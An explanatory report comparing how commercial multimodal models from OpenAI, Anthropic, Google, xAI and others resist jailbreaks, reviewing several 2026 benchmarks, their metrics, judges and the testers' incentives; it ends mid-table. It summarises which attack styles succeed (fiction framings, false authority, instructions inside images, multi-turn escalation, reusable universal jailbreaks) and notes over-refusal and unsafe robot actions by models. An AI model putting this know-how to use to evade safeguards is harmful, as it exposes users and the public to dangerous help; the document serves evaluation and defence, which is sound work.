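# How commercial multimodal AI models compare in refusing harmful requests, and why the rankings change

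## What is measured when multimodal models are ranked for safety?

A multimodal AI model accepts or produces more than one kind of content, usually text and images in commercial products. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) sell such models to consumers and businesses, and train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack or a fraud. Because some users try to get round these refusals, researchers send the same harmful requests to several vendors' models and rank the models by how rarely each one gives harmful help. They want to measure refusal robustness, which is how reliably a system keeps refusing harmful requests despite such attempts.

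Two such tests can rank the same vendors in opposite orders. Between late June and mid-July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked the flagships of four vendors, meaning the most capable model each offered for general use at the time. A random search found 18 reusable attacks against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and none against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). In *aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation of safety, security and privacy that appeared in August, Google's Gemini 3 scored 77.15 for resistance to attack, higher than GPT-5's 71.60. The two teams tested different releases, used different attacks and counted different things, so both results can be right. There is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*,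 a technical report from the policy research organisation GovAI.

### From request to reply

When a user sends a picture with a question, the system splits the text into short units called tokens, and an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that a neural network can process together with the text. The network then writes its answer one token at a time. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from September to November 2026, is typical. OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text and images as inputs and text as the only output.

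A harmful request can arrive in words, in a picture, or split between the two. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), a study from the data company Appen, sorted its image-and-text prompts into three forms: harmful words inside an image, harmful words beside a harmless image, and a harmful image with harmless words. A filter that checks only typed text would miss the first form.

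A vendor that runs a model on its own computers can stop a harmful request at several points. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term "misuse safeguards" for the technical measures with which developers try to prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples until it declines harmful requests by itself. Other safeguards are separate programs, often smaller AI models. An input filter checks the request before the main model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also lists monitors that check the model's written reasoning before the answer appears.

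The last layer is the account, which lets a vendor keep records of what a customer asks, look for patterns across conversations and restrict users. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI goes further by making the model's behaviour depend on the account. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and dangerous uses) from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a vendor's report on a model's safety tests at release.

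A safety filter may send a query to another model instead of ending the conversation. Anthropic says that in most Claude applications, queries that trigger Fable 5.2's cybersecurity safeguards go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and those that trigger its biology safeguards go to Claude Opus 5. A tester who sends biology prompts to "Fable 5.2" in such an application may therefore be scoring replies from Opus 5.

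Testers also differ in which layers they test. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra alone, without the classifiers that protect the product, and says so in the card. Timm and colleagues sent their prompts through each vendor's public programming interface (API), so they tested the model together with any defences the vendor had placed there, which is close to what a developer buys. A model with weak refusal training behind a good output filter would do badly on the first kind of test and well on the second.

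### One hundred prompts and two systems

In a hypothetical test, a tester writes 100 harmful prompts. Each prompt includes a jailbreak, an input designed to make a system comply with a request it would normally refuse. The tester sends every prompt to both System A and System B and collects 200 replies. A judge, either a person or another AI model, decides whether each reply is harmful. In this example, the judge also separates refusals from harmless answers, in which the system responds but provides nothing dangerous.

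| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 70 | 40 |
| Harmless answers | 18 | 52 |
| Harmful answers | 12 | 8 |
| Attack success rate | 12% | 8% |
| Safe rate | 88% | 92% |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that produced harmful output. The safe rate is the share that produced refusals or harmless answers. Each rate is 1 minus the other, and researchers differ in which they publish. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), for example, defines its "robustness coefficient" as 1 minus the ASR. System B ranks first by four percentage points, but with only 100 prompts, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

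System B also refused far less often than System A. It answered more than half of the prompts without revealing anything dangerous, for example by explaining a risk in general terms. A tester who counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would report 30% for System A and 60% for System B, which would reverse their ranking. This error has been measured in Gemma, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that counting non-refusals overstated harmful success two- to threefold for attacks developed on the model under test, and six- to sixteenfold for attacks carried over from another Gemma generation.

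Many testers avoid the error by asking only whether the reply is harmful. OpenAI's "safe completion" rate, for example, is the share of responses that do not break the company's safety policies, whether or not the model refused. Van Doren and Ford had human raters score each reply from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, so a refusal and a harmless answer could both earn a 1. The raters also marked which of the 1s were flat refusals, because a model can lower its measured harm just by refusing, and readers of the results would want to know whether it did.

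A system that refused every request would have a perfect safe rate but be useless. To measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, testers need a separate set of harmless prompts. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, ranks models by risk score on its FORTRESS leaderboard and gives the over-refusal score in parentheses beside it.

Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends as much on the jailbreak as on the request inside it. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with harmful requests, first in plain words and then with jailbreaks, and the rate of harmful replies rose from 4.33% to 33.07%. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a later model in the same line, the rate was 3.33% on plain requests and 1.73% with jailbreaks. The two models look nearly alike on plain requests alone. MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes benchmarks,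 has built a jailbreak test around the difference between a model's results with and without jailbreaks, which *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the "Resilience Gap".

Studies also differ in what they count as one success. Van Doren and Ford sent each prompt once and counted harmful replies. In one test, OpenAI gives an automated attacker several attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, which are reusable attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. A model would have a high attack success rate but no universal jailbreaks if many different attacks each worked on half of the requests.

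The studies also differ in who or what judges whether a reply is harmful. Appen used 17 trained annotators, who did not know which model had written each reply. Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score each reply on how far it complied with the request, whether it addressed the attacker's actual goal, and how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the reply passed all three thresholds. Strict criteria like these lower every model's attack success rate, and a judge's mistakes can also raise or lower it.

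### Who runs the tests

Vendors test their own models before release and publish some of the results. They know their systems best and can run tests that outsiders can't, but they also want to sell the model. The design of a test can skew the results even when the vendor is honest. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used prompts that automated attackers had written to break its earlier models. The earlier models scored worse, which OpenAI notes was to be expected. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI complains that vendors usually compare a model with its own predecessor. Buyers learn from this that the model has improved, but not how it compares with competitors' models.

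Companies that sell testing or data services also publish comparisons. Appen and Scale AI supply AI developers with data and human ratings. Gray Swan, which makes automated attack tools, worked with OpenAI to test how GPT-6 Astra handles malicious instructions hidden in other people's content. A study that exposes weaknesses is good advertising for such a company, but the vendors it would expose are customers or might become customers. Outsiders can't easily tell which interest has more influence.

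Academic researchers have less money at stake, but their careers depend on publications, and a new benchmark is easier to publish if well-known models fail it than if they all pass. They also tend to work with whatever models are publicly available, and their budgets limit how many prompts they can send.

FAR.AI is a nonprofit with a policy aim. Together with its ranking, it published a "Minimal Standard" for safeguards and suggested that governments could make it a condition of public purchasing. A wide spread between vendors strengthens the case for such a condition. FAR.AI also works with the companies it ranks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that it tests models for developers before release. Gleave leads FAR.AI and co-authored the ranking. The two argue that vendors have an incentive to play down what outsiders find,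 which is plausible, though they are a party to the dispute. In FAR.AI's favour, it published its method at length and warns that a model is not necessarily secure just because the test found no universal jailbreak.

Government institutes have nothing to sell. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates safeguards because it expects them to matter more as models become more capable, and it wants developers to get better at evaluating them. But these institutes need the cooperation of the companies they examine to get more than public access to their models.

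### The flagships of December 2026

All four vendors have replaced the flagships that FAR.AI tested in the summer.

| Vendor | Flagship in December 2026 | Released or opened for general use | Flagship in FAR.AI's summer 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
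| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.5 |

Anthropic also has Claude Mythos 5.2, but security teams and life scientists must apply to use it, so ordinary customers get Fable 5.2. OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on the same day as Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Google at first gave Carbon only to a group of cybersecurity defenders, then opened it to paying users two weeks later (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Its newer Gemini 4 Neon is a mid-tier model, according to the headline of Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026). Grok 4.8, the successor to Grok 4.6, was still in beta testing on 29 November, according to *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group.

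Most published comparisons are older than FAR.AI's. The August 2026 ranking in *aiXamine* covers GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were already available in July. Van Doren and Ford, who published in 2025, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. A buyer in December 2026 would be unlikely to choose any of these models, and a vendor's first place in an old ranking is weak evidence about the model it sells now.

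Many rankings of multimodal models used no pictures. Van Doren and Ford found in 2025 that safety benchmarks were still mostly about text, and more recent tests have only partly changed that. Of the 67 techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit, the only ones that use images are some of the 17 that disguise or convert a request, for instance by turning its text into a picture. OpenAI does test GPT-6 Astra on harmful requests that combine text and images, but it reports this test separately from its jailbreak tests. A high safe rate on this test shows how the model handles a forbidden request with a picture attached, but not how it would handle a picture designed to get past its defences.

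## Which vendors' systems resist best on the same image-and-text tests?

OpenAI's models resisted harmful prompts best in two large 2026 comparisons that gave several vendors' models the same prompts in pictures and text. The studies ranked the other vendors differently. Alibaba's Qwen models came second in one and next to last among the commercial models in the other. Only one study tested Anthropic's Claude.

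### Five models and seven sets of prompts

In January, a team led by Fudan University in Shanghai published the first comparison, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team tested five models that read images and text: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. They also tested two image generators, for a total of seven models; a second version of the paper covers six. The team chose leading systems on general capability benchmarks but included no Claude model, so the study doesn't show where Anthropic ranks. Grok 4.1 Fast is built for speed, so it is an uneven match for GPT-5.2.

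Four of the benchmarks were ordinary, meaning their prompts are harmful but contain no jailbreak. Together they supplied 4,852 prompts. MemeSafetyBench (390 prompts) uses internet memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge. In MIS (510), the harm emerges only when the model combines several images. USB-SafeBench (3,785) covers a wide range of risks, and SIUO (167) pairs a harmless picture with harmless words that together invite an unsafe answer.

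Three adversarial sets supplied another 8,138 prompts. VLJailbreakBench (2,738 prompts) contains image-and-text jailbreaks that AI models refined over several turns of dialogue. JailbreakV-28K, which supplied 360 of its prompts, adds images to jailbreak templates written for text-only models. MM-SafetyBench (5,040 prompts) relies on misleading pictures. Qwen3Guard, a free safety classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. It comes from the Qwen team at Alibaba, which also made one of the models tested.

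The table gives the safe rates in per cent, with the team's results for text attacks in the last column.

| Model | Ordinary average | VLJailbreakBench | JailbreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench | Adversarial average | Text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.14 | 98.54 | 98.33 | 94.84 | 97.24 | 54.26 |
| Qwen3-VL | 83.32 | 60.57 | 86.17 | 89.94 | 78.89 | 33.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.53 | 61.61 | 74.32 | 90.38 | 75.44 | 41.17 |
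| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.97 | 45.65 | 76.04 | 85.32 | 68.34 | 46.39 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 72.04 | 41.72 | 55.56 | 78.75 | 58.68 | 31.43 |

GPT-5.2 led by almost nine points on the ordinary sets and by 18 on the adversarial ones. It ranked first on six of the seven sets and trailed Qwen3-VL by about a point on the seventh, SIUO. With this many prompts, its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Second place is much less secure. The averages give every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. Qwen3-VL beat Gemini 3 Pro on three of the seven sets, and they are the three smallest. If every prompt counts equally, Gemini 3 Pro moves ahead, by 81.5% to 80.0% on the ordinary prompts and by a tenth of a point on the adversarial ones. (Grok's adversarial average also contains a slip. Its three results average 69.00%, which doesn't change its rank.)

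The benchmarks differ in difficulty, too. On memes, safe rates ranged from 55.38% for Grok to 88.69% for GPT-5.2, while on SIUO even Grok reached 87.43%. Some of the failures were serious. Doubao 1.8, for example, gave procedural help with a biological hazard in reply to a prompt with no jailbreak. Other failures are more debatable. Ma and colleagues' example for GPT-5.2 is an analytical account of how extremists recruit young people online. They regard it as a practical guide, but much of the text they print from it could appear in a newspaper.

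### How jailbreaks can lead to higher scores

GPT-5.2 and Grok scored higher on the adversarial sets than on the ordinary ones, although the abstract describes all models as "degrading substantially" under attack. On MM-SafetyBench, all five models scored above their averages on the ordinary sets.

The attacks were fixed and already public, so vendors had time to train against them. MM-SafetyBench dates from 2023, JailbreakV-28K from 2024 and VLJailbreakBench from 2025. Four of the five models did best on the oldest set and worst on the newest, as one would expect if defences catch up with published attacks. But three sets are too few to confirm that pattern, and the team used the hard portion of the newest one, which could also explain the worse results on it.

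The tests also included no attacks that adapt to the model under test. Ma and colleagues left out attacks that query the target repeatedly because producing adversarial images that way was too slow and unstable. They still think it reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to withstand such attacks, but that is a lot to infer from results on old prompts.

The ordinary and adversarial sets also contain different requests. A hateful implication in a meme may be harder to spot than a blunt request inside a familiar jailbreak template, so Grok's small rise doesn't show that jailbreaks fail against it. Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to shallow guardrails that attacks barely affect, but Grok's average combines results on the three sets that range from 45.65% to 85.32%.

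*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) gives results for the same requests with and without jailbreaks. Across all the systems it covers, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three systems (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, perhaps because a recognisable jailbreak reveals the user's intentions.

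### The same five models under text attacks

The text test was much harder. Ma and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and applied 30 attacks from ten families to each, including some that adapt over a conversation. GPT-5.2's safe rate was 54.26% on the text test, compared with 97.24% on the adversarial image sets. The image sets had no adaptive attacks, so the gap is poor evidence that these models handle pictures better than text.

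The team also counted the requests on which a model withstood all 30 attacks. GPT-5.2 did so on 6 of the 100, Grok on 4, Gemini 3 Pro on 2, and Qwen3-VL and Doubao 1.8 on none. These counts use each attack's original success criteria instead of Qwen3Guard's labels.

Qwen3Guard labelled 80.76% of GPT-5.2's replies as refusals, far more than it labelled safe. Ma and colleagues explain that a reply can start with a refusal and then provide the harmful content. The gap between the two figures means that at least a quarter of GPT-5.2's replies were labelled as refusals but not as safe. That share is surprisingly large, and some of it may be classifier error.

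Grok scored 46.39% on text attacks, which was second best and ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, although Ma and colleagues' summary ranks it "last or near-last across all dimensions". That description does fit the ordinary tests, where Grok came last with both text and images, and the regulatory compliance test, where it scored 45.97%. The summary also gives 45.97% as Grok's multilingual score, apparently by mistake. The other four models' multilingual scores are each the average of four results, and averaging Grok's four results gives 61.75%, which is ahead of Doubao.

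The project's web page has different numbers again. Ma and colleagues report there that GPT-5.2 withstood every text attack on 82% of requests, but the figure in the paper is 6%. The page may reflect another draft. The paper's tables are the safer source because the definitions appear alongside them.

Language can matter as much as the choice of model. Under one attack, 97% of Grok's responses were safe in English, but only 3% were safe in Chinese.

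### Refusing to draw

A chat model that declines a request can explain why or answer the harmless part. An image generator can block the request or, without telling the user, draw something milder than they asked for. Ma and colleagues call this substitution "implicit sanitization" and found it typical of Google's Nano Banana Pro, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 relied more on blocking.

In the first test, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream each blocked about 21% of 315 openly harmful prompts. If harmless pictures count as safe along with blocked requests, Nano Banana Pro was safe on 52% of the prompts and Seedream on 40%. The paper's summary gives 60.00% and 47.94% for the same test, but the detailed results and the web page both give the lower figures.

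The second test used two published jailbreak methods, with 100 prompts each for nudity, violence and hate, and Grok 4 Fast as the judge. The headline safe rates were 54.00% for Nano Banana Pro and 19.67% for Seedream. This time, however, only a harmless picture counted as safe, so every blocked request lowered the score. Under the stronger jailbreak method, Seedream blocked more than half of the nudity and violence prompts, and none of those blocks counted as safe.

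The share of prompts that led to a harmful picture is a fairer measure. Under the stronger method, the results were:

| Category | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 25% | 12% |
| Violence and gore | 25% | 19% |
| Hate | 33% | 84% |
| Average | 27.67% | 38.33% |

On this measure, Nano Banana Pro's lead shrinks from 34 points to about 11, and all of it comes from the hate category. A company that mainly worries about nudity would have reason to prefer Seedream. The difference on violence could be due to chance.

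Testers can't always tell whether a generator has refused. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) measured how often generators refused prompts involving protected characters, logos and celebrities, and separately how often protected content appeared in the pictures. The original Nano Banana had no error code for filtered content, so the testers counted its "unknown" error as a refusal after checking by hand that it appeared for prompts other models had filtered.

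### MMJailBench: changing one part of the prompt at a time

The second large comparison, *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), appeared in August. It combined 272 harmful goals with six ways of framing the request (as fiction or academic analysis, for example), five kinds of accompanying picture, and two ways of delivering the instruction, as typed text or as writing inside an image. The team sent all 16,320 resulting prompts to each of 16 models. Because two prompts could differ in only one of these four elements, the researchers could measure how much that element mattered.

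GPT-5 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the eight models that Wang and colleagues classify as proprietary. The last two columns give gaps in percentage points, first between the most and least successful framings, then between the two ways of delivering the instruction.

| Model | Average ASR | Gap between framings | Gap between typed and pictured instructions |
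|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.17% | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.96% | 32.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.50% | 59.7 | 34.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.80% | 44.3 | 34.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 42.61% | 70.6 | 4.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 47.79% | 80.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62.02% | 42.6 | 9.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.38% | 62.6 | 1.5 |

GPT-5 judged every model's replies, including its own, which is a reason for caution about its first place. The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship when it came out in 2025, whereas the Gemini, Grok and Doubao entries are faster or lighter versions. One model also doesn't represent a vendor's whole range. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had an attack success rate of 19.84%, less than a third of the rate for Alibaba's commercial Qwen3-VL-Plus.

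A single average also hides large differences between kinds of harm. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 11.94% of the time when the goal was violence and 42.14% when it was deception. The 16 models were generally weaker against cyber abuse, economic harm, privacy violations and deception.

Wording affected the attack success rate more than anything else an attacker can change without changing the goal. Pictures mattered less, and their effect depended on what they showed. The success rate was 34.77% without an image. A blank image, random noise or a nature photograph raised it by at most 2.19 percentage points, while a picture related to the request raised it by 8 to 13 points. Pictures suggesting that the user had official permission raised it the most. In Gemma 3 12B, an open model, Wang and colleagues found that these pictures were associated with less attention to the words naming the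 harmful task, at the layer where the pictures had the most effect.

Attacks succeeded less often on average when the instruction was written inside an image (40.59%) than when it was typed as text (50.70%). Models sometimes misread the writing in the image, but excluding those cases narrows the gap only slightly, to 42.34% against 50.89%.

The gap between vendors can shrink when the danger lies in what a picture shows. *Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) paired pictures of a situation with questions that never state a harmful goal. It used 75 such tasks, with each picture shown in five visual styles. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful assistance in 45.6% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 54.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 66.7%. These are the vendors' smaller models. With only 75 separate tasks, Claude's lead over GPT could be due to chance, but all three rates are far above GPT-5's 2.17%.

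### Why refusals learned on text may fail on images

Developers usually build a multimodal model by attaching an image encoder to a text model that has already learned to refuse harmful written requests. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) argue in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that the combined model typically inherits those refusals but gets little safety training with images, because unsafe image-and-text examples are harder to collect.

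Whether the inherited refusals work depends on how the model represents a picture internally. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for prompts that the model refuses, do the same for prompts that it accepts, and subtract the second average from the first:

*refusal direction = average when refusing − average when accepting*

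The further a prompt's activations lie along this direction, the more the model tends to refuse. D'Incà and colleagues calculated the direction from text alone in three small open models, then strengthened it while the models described pictures. In most layers, the models refused to describe unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the direction calculated from text partly carried over to pictures.

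But the models also refused many harmless pictures, as many as 96.4% of them at one layer of Gemma 3. The researchers found that pictures of every kind shared a component along the refusal direction, which blurred the difference between safe and unsafe ones. They estimated this component from meaningless, randomly coloured images, and subtracting it separated safe and unsafe pictures much better.

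*MMAligner* (2026) reports a shift in the opposite direction. It used text prompts to locate the boundary between refusing and answering, and found that unsafe prompts with images tended to fall on the answering side, although the boundary still worked. In both studies, a boundary that separates safe from unsafe text is in the wrong place for prompts with images.

*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave three open models the same written safety guidance and put the harmful instruction in either text or an image. Moving it from text to an image raised the ASR from 0.0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision and from 2.0% to 21.0% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that instructions in images were less successful on average. But the effect of the instruction's form also varied greatly among the models they tested, and they gave those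 models no special guidance that might work better on text.

All of this evidence about the cause comes from open models, whose activations anyone can inspect, unlike those of GPT or Claude. The explanation may apply only partly to GPT and Claude, because their vendors may have trained them on many more harmful images or put filters in front of them.

### Late-2026 flagships, audio and video

Few tests show images to the newest flagship models. Timm and colleagues compared four vendors' flagships in the summer, but almost entirely with text. The closest thing to an image test of the current generation is a robotics paper, *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), published on 24 November. It tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2 and three open-weight models, but no Gemini or Grok models.

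Alt's prompts are harmless instructions given in scenes that make them dangerous, rather than jailbreaks. In one, the user asks a robot to light a candle just below a curtain. If the model declines, the user insists up to three times. Alt ran eleven such tasks in six settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The two GPT models took the dangerous action in at most 10% of cases in every setting, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 11% to 31%, depending on the setting. Fable flagged the hazard before acting in all but one of its unsafe cases.

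Replacing a written description of the scene with an image raised the rate of unsafe actions by 11 points across the six models. That looks like the effect in MMJailBench, but the candle task alone accounts for 31 of the 75 additional unsafe cases. Alt notes that some hazards, including the height of the curtain above the candle, are easier to notice in one format than the other. Some of the increase may therefore come from what the models could see rather than from weaker caution.

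Comparisons using audio or video are even scarcer. *Omni-UBench* (October 2026) mentions only "a few recent efforts" to evaluate the safety of audio and video models, and it tests safety filters rather than vendors' flagship models. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) compared attacks on five models that accept speech, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o-audio. Text attacks had the highest average success rate, and text attacks converted into speech often matched or outperformed attacks designed for audio.

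## Does the ranking hold when the attacker is more persistent?

The image-and-text comparisons sent models prewritten prompts and counted each refusal as a pass. Outside a test, an attacker can reply to a refusal with another message or try a different attack. Two 2026 studies each tested one of these approaches. Cisco, the networking and security company, let attackers adapt over a conversation. FAR.AI ran hundreds of ready-made attacks against each flagship model and worked out what it would cost to find one that works reliably.

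In both studies, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted attacks better than Google's and xAI's. The rest of the ranking was less stable. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose from twelfth of 15 to first when Cisco tested the models with conversations instead of single prompts, and Grok's rank depended on one setting.

### One prompt or a whole conversation

Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) on 27 May. It covers 15 proprietary models from five vendors, counting Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning as two. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or roughly 97 conversations per model with about five attacks in each. The multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those attacks that achieved the attacker's aim, not the share of conversations.

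The table shows nine of the 15, ordered by single-turn ASR.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
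| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

The other six are four Claude models and two small versions of GPT-5.4, Mini and Nano. Their multi-turn rates ranged from 12.18% to 16.20%.

On single prompts, GPT-5.4 was only about half a point behind Claude Opus 4.5, so a buyer could have treated them as equals. In conversations, it was more than 13 points behind and ranked tenth, below every Claude model and its own Mini and Nano versions. Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate was 46 points lower than Nova Lite's on single prompts but 44 points higher in conversations.

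Conley and Chang stress that the attack success rate rose ninefold for GPT-5.4 and fourfold for Gemini. These multiples are misleading because GPT-5.4's rate started so low. Even after the rise, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded only a third as often as attacks on Gemini.

All three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts, which is odd if a conversation simply gives the attacker more chances. Conley and Chang call Nova 2 Lite a "genuinely interesting outlier" and describe their analysis as comparative rather than causal. One possible explanation is that the two tests covered different subjects. Single-turn attacks succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, whereas the multi-turn categories include murder, bomb threats and the extraction of hidden prompts. The Nova models might refuse violent requests more often than profane ones.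 Each change in the table therefore reflects both the attacker's persistence and the difference in subjects.

In its summary of the study, Cisco also suggests that models with wide gaps between the two rates tended to come from labs that publicly emphasise capability, and models with narrow gaps from labs that emphasise safety. The Claude models fit this pattern, since none has a gap above 15 points, the level at which Cisco recommends reviewing a model by hand. But five vendors are very few to support such a claim, and OpenAI's models differ from each other, with GPT-5.4 above 15 points and Mini and Nano below.

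Small differences near the top of the multi-turn ranking could be due to chance, including Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 and the order of the six models between 11% and 14%. For a model with a rate near 11%, the margin of error is about three points either way if every attack counts as independent. Attacks within one conversation are not independent, so the true margin is wider. The gaps between these models and both Gemini 3 Pro and Grok are far too large to be due to chance.

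Attack success depended much more on the target model than on the strategy. The attackers used five families of strategy: role-play, misdirection, reframing a refusal, splitting a request into pieces, and gradual escalation. Averaged over all the models, success rates ranged only from 20.04% for escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each strategy family, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

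Cisco has a commercial interest in high attack success rates. It sells a product, Cisco AI Defense, and argues in its summary that companies need protection outside the model because no model withstands repeated attack. Conley and Chang acknowledge that they tested the models without the system prompts, content filters and other controls of a finished product, which could do much better. They also took their success labels from Cisco's own pipeline without rechecking them, so it is hard to know how many of the "successes" would have been useful to an attacker.

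### Grok with reasoning switched on

Many models can reason in writing before they answer, and customers can often switch this reasoning on or off. Grok 4.1 Fast had a multi-turn ASR of 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on, a difference of 44.83 points. Its single-turn ASR was about ten points lower with reasoning on. This is the cleanest comparison in Cisco's study because only the reasoning setting changed.

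Timm and colleagues also think models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning levels, because the model has more room to notice manipulation and because a monitor can read the reasoning and step in. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, adds in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that even a jailbroken model tends to discuss the harmful task openly in its reasoning. Cisco set out to test models rather than products, so a monitor is the less likely explanation for Grok's improvement.

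Which model ranks last also depends on the reasoning setting. With reasoning on, Grok's multi-turn ASR was 30 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, and with reasoning off it was 15 points higher. A ranking that listed only "Grok 4.1 Fast", without the setting, could place it above or below Gemini. Cisco compared the two settings for only one model, though, and others may gain much less from reasoning.

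### The price of a reusable attack

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard measures persistence in money. Timm and colleagues used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that are dangerous regardless of who makes them, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

Repeating a request without a jailbreak rarely got it answered. Each of the 360 requests was sent ten times and counted as answered if any of the ten replies complied. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

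The team built jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques. Of these, 23 are basic framings that carry the request, such as fiction or document completion. Another 21 are additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 convert the request into another form, and six are scripted follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, and the team drew 1,000 of these combinations at random.

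Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72. The first stage loses few good attacks, because one that works on 75% of requests would fail it less than 3% of the time if its successes are independent.

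FAR.AI also checked its automated judge against human labels, which Cisco's report does not do. The judge agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not jailbroken and missed 23.6% of those that were. The published counts are therefore probably too low, but the judge missed about as many for Gemini as for Grok, so this should not affect their order.

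| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
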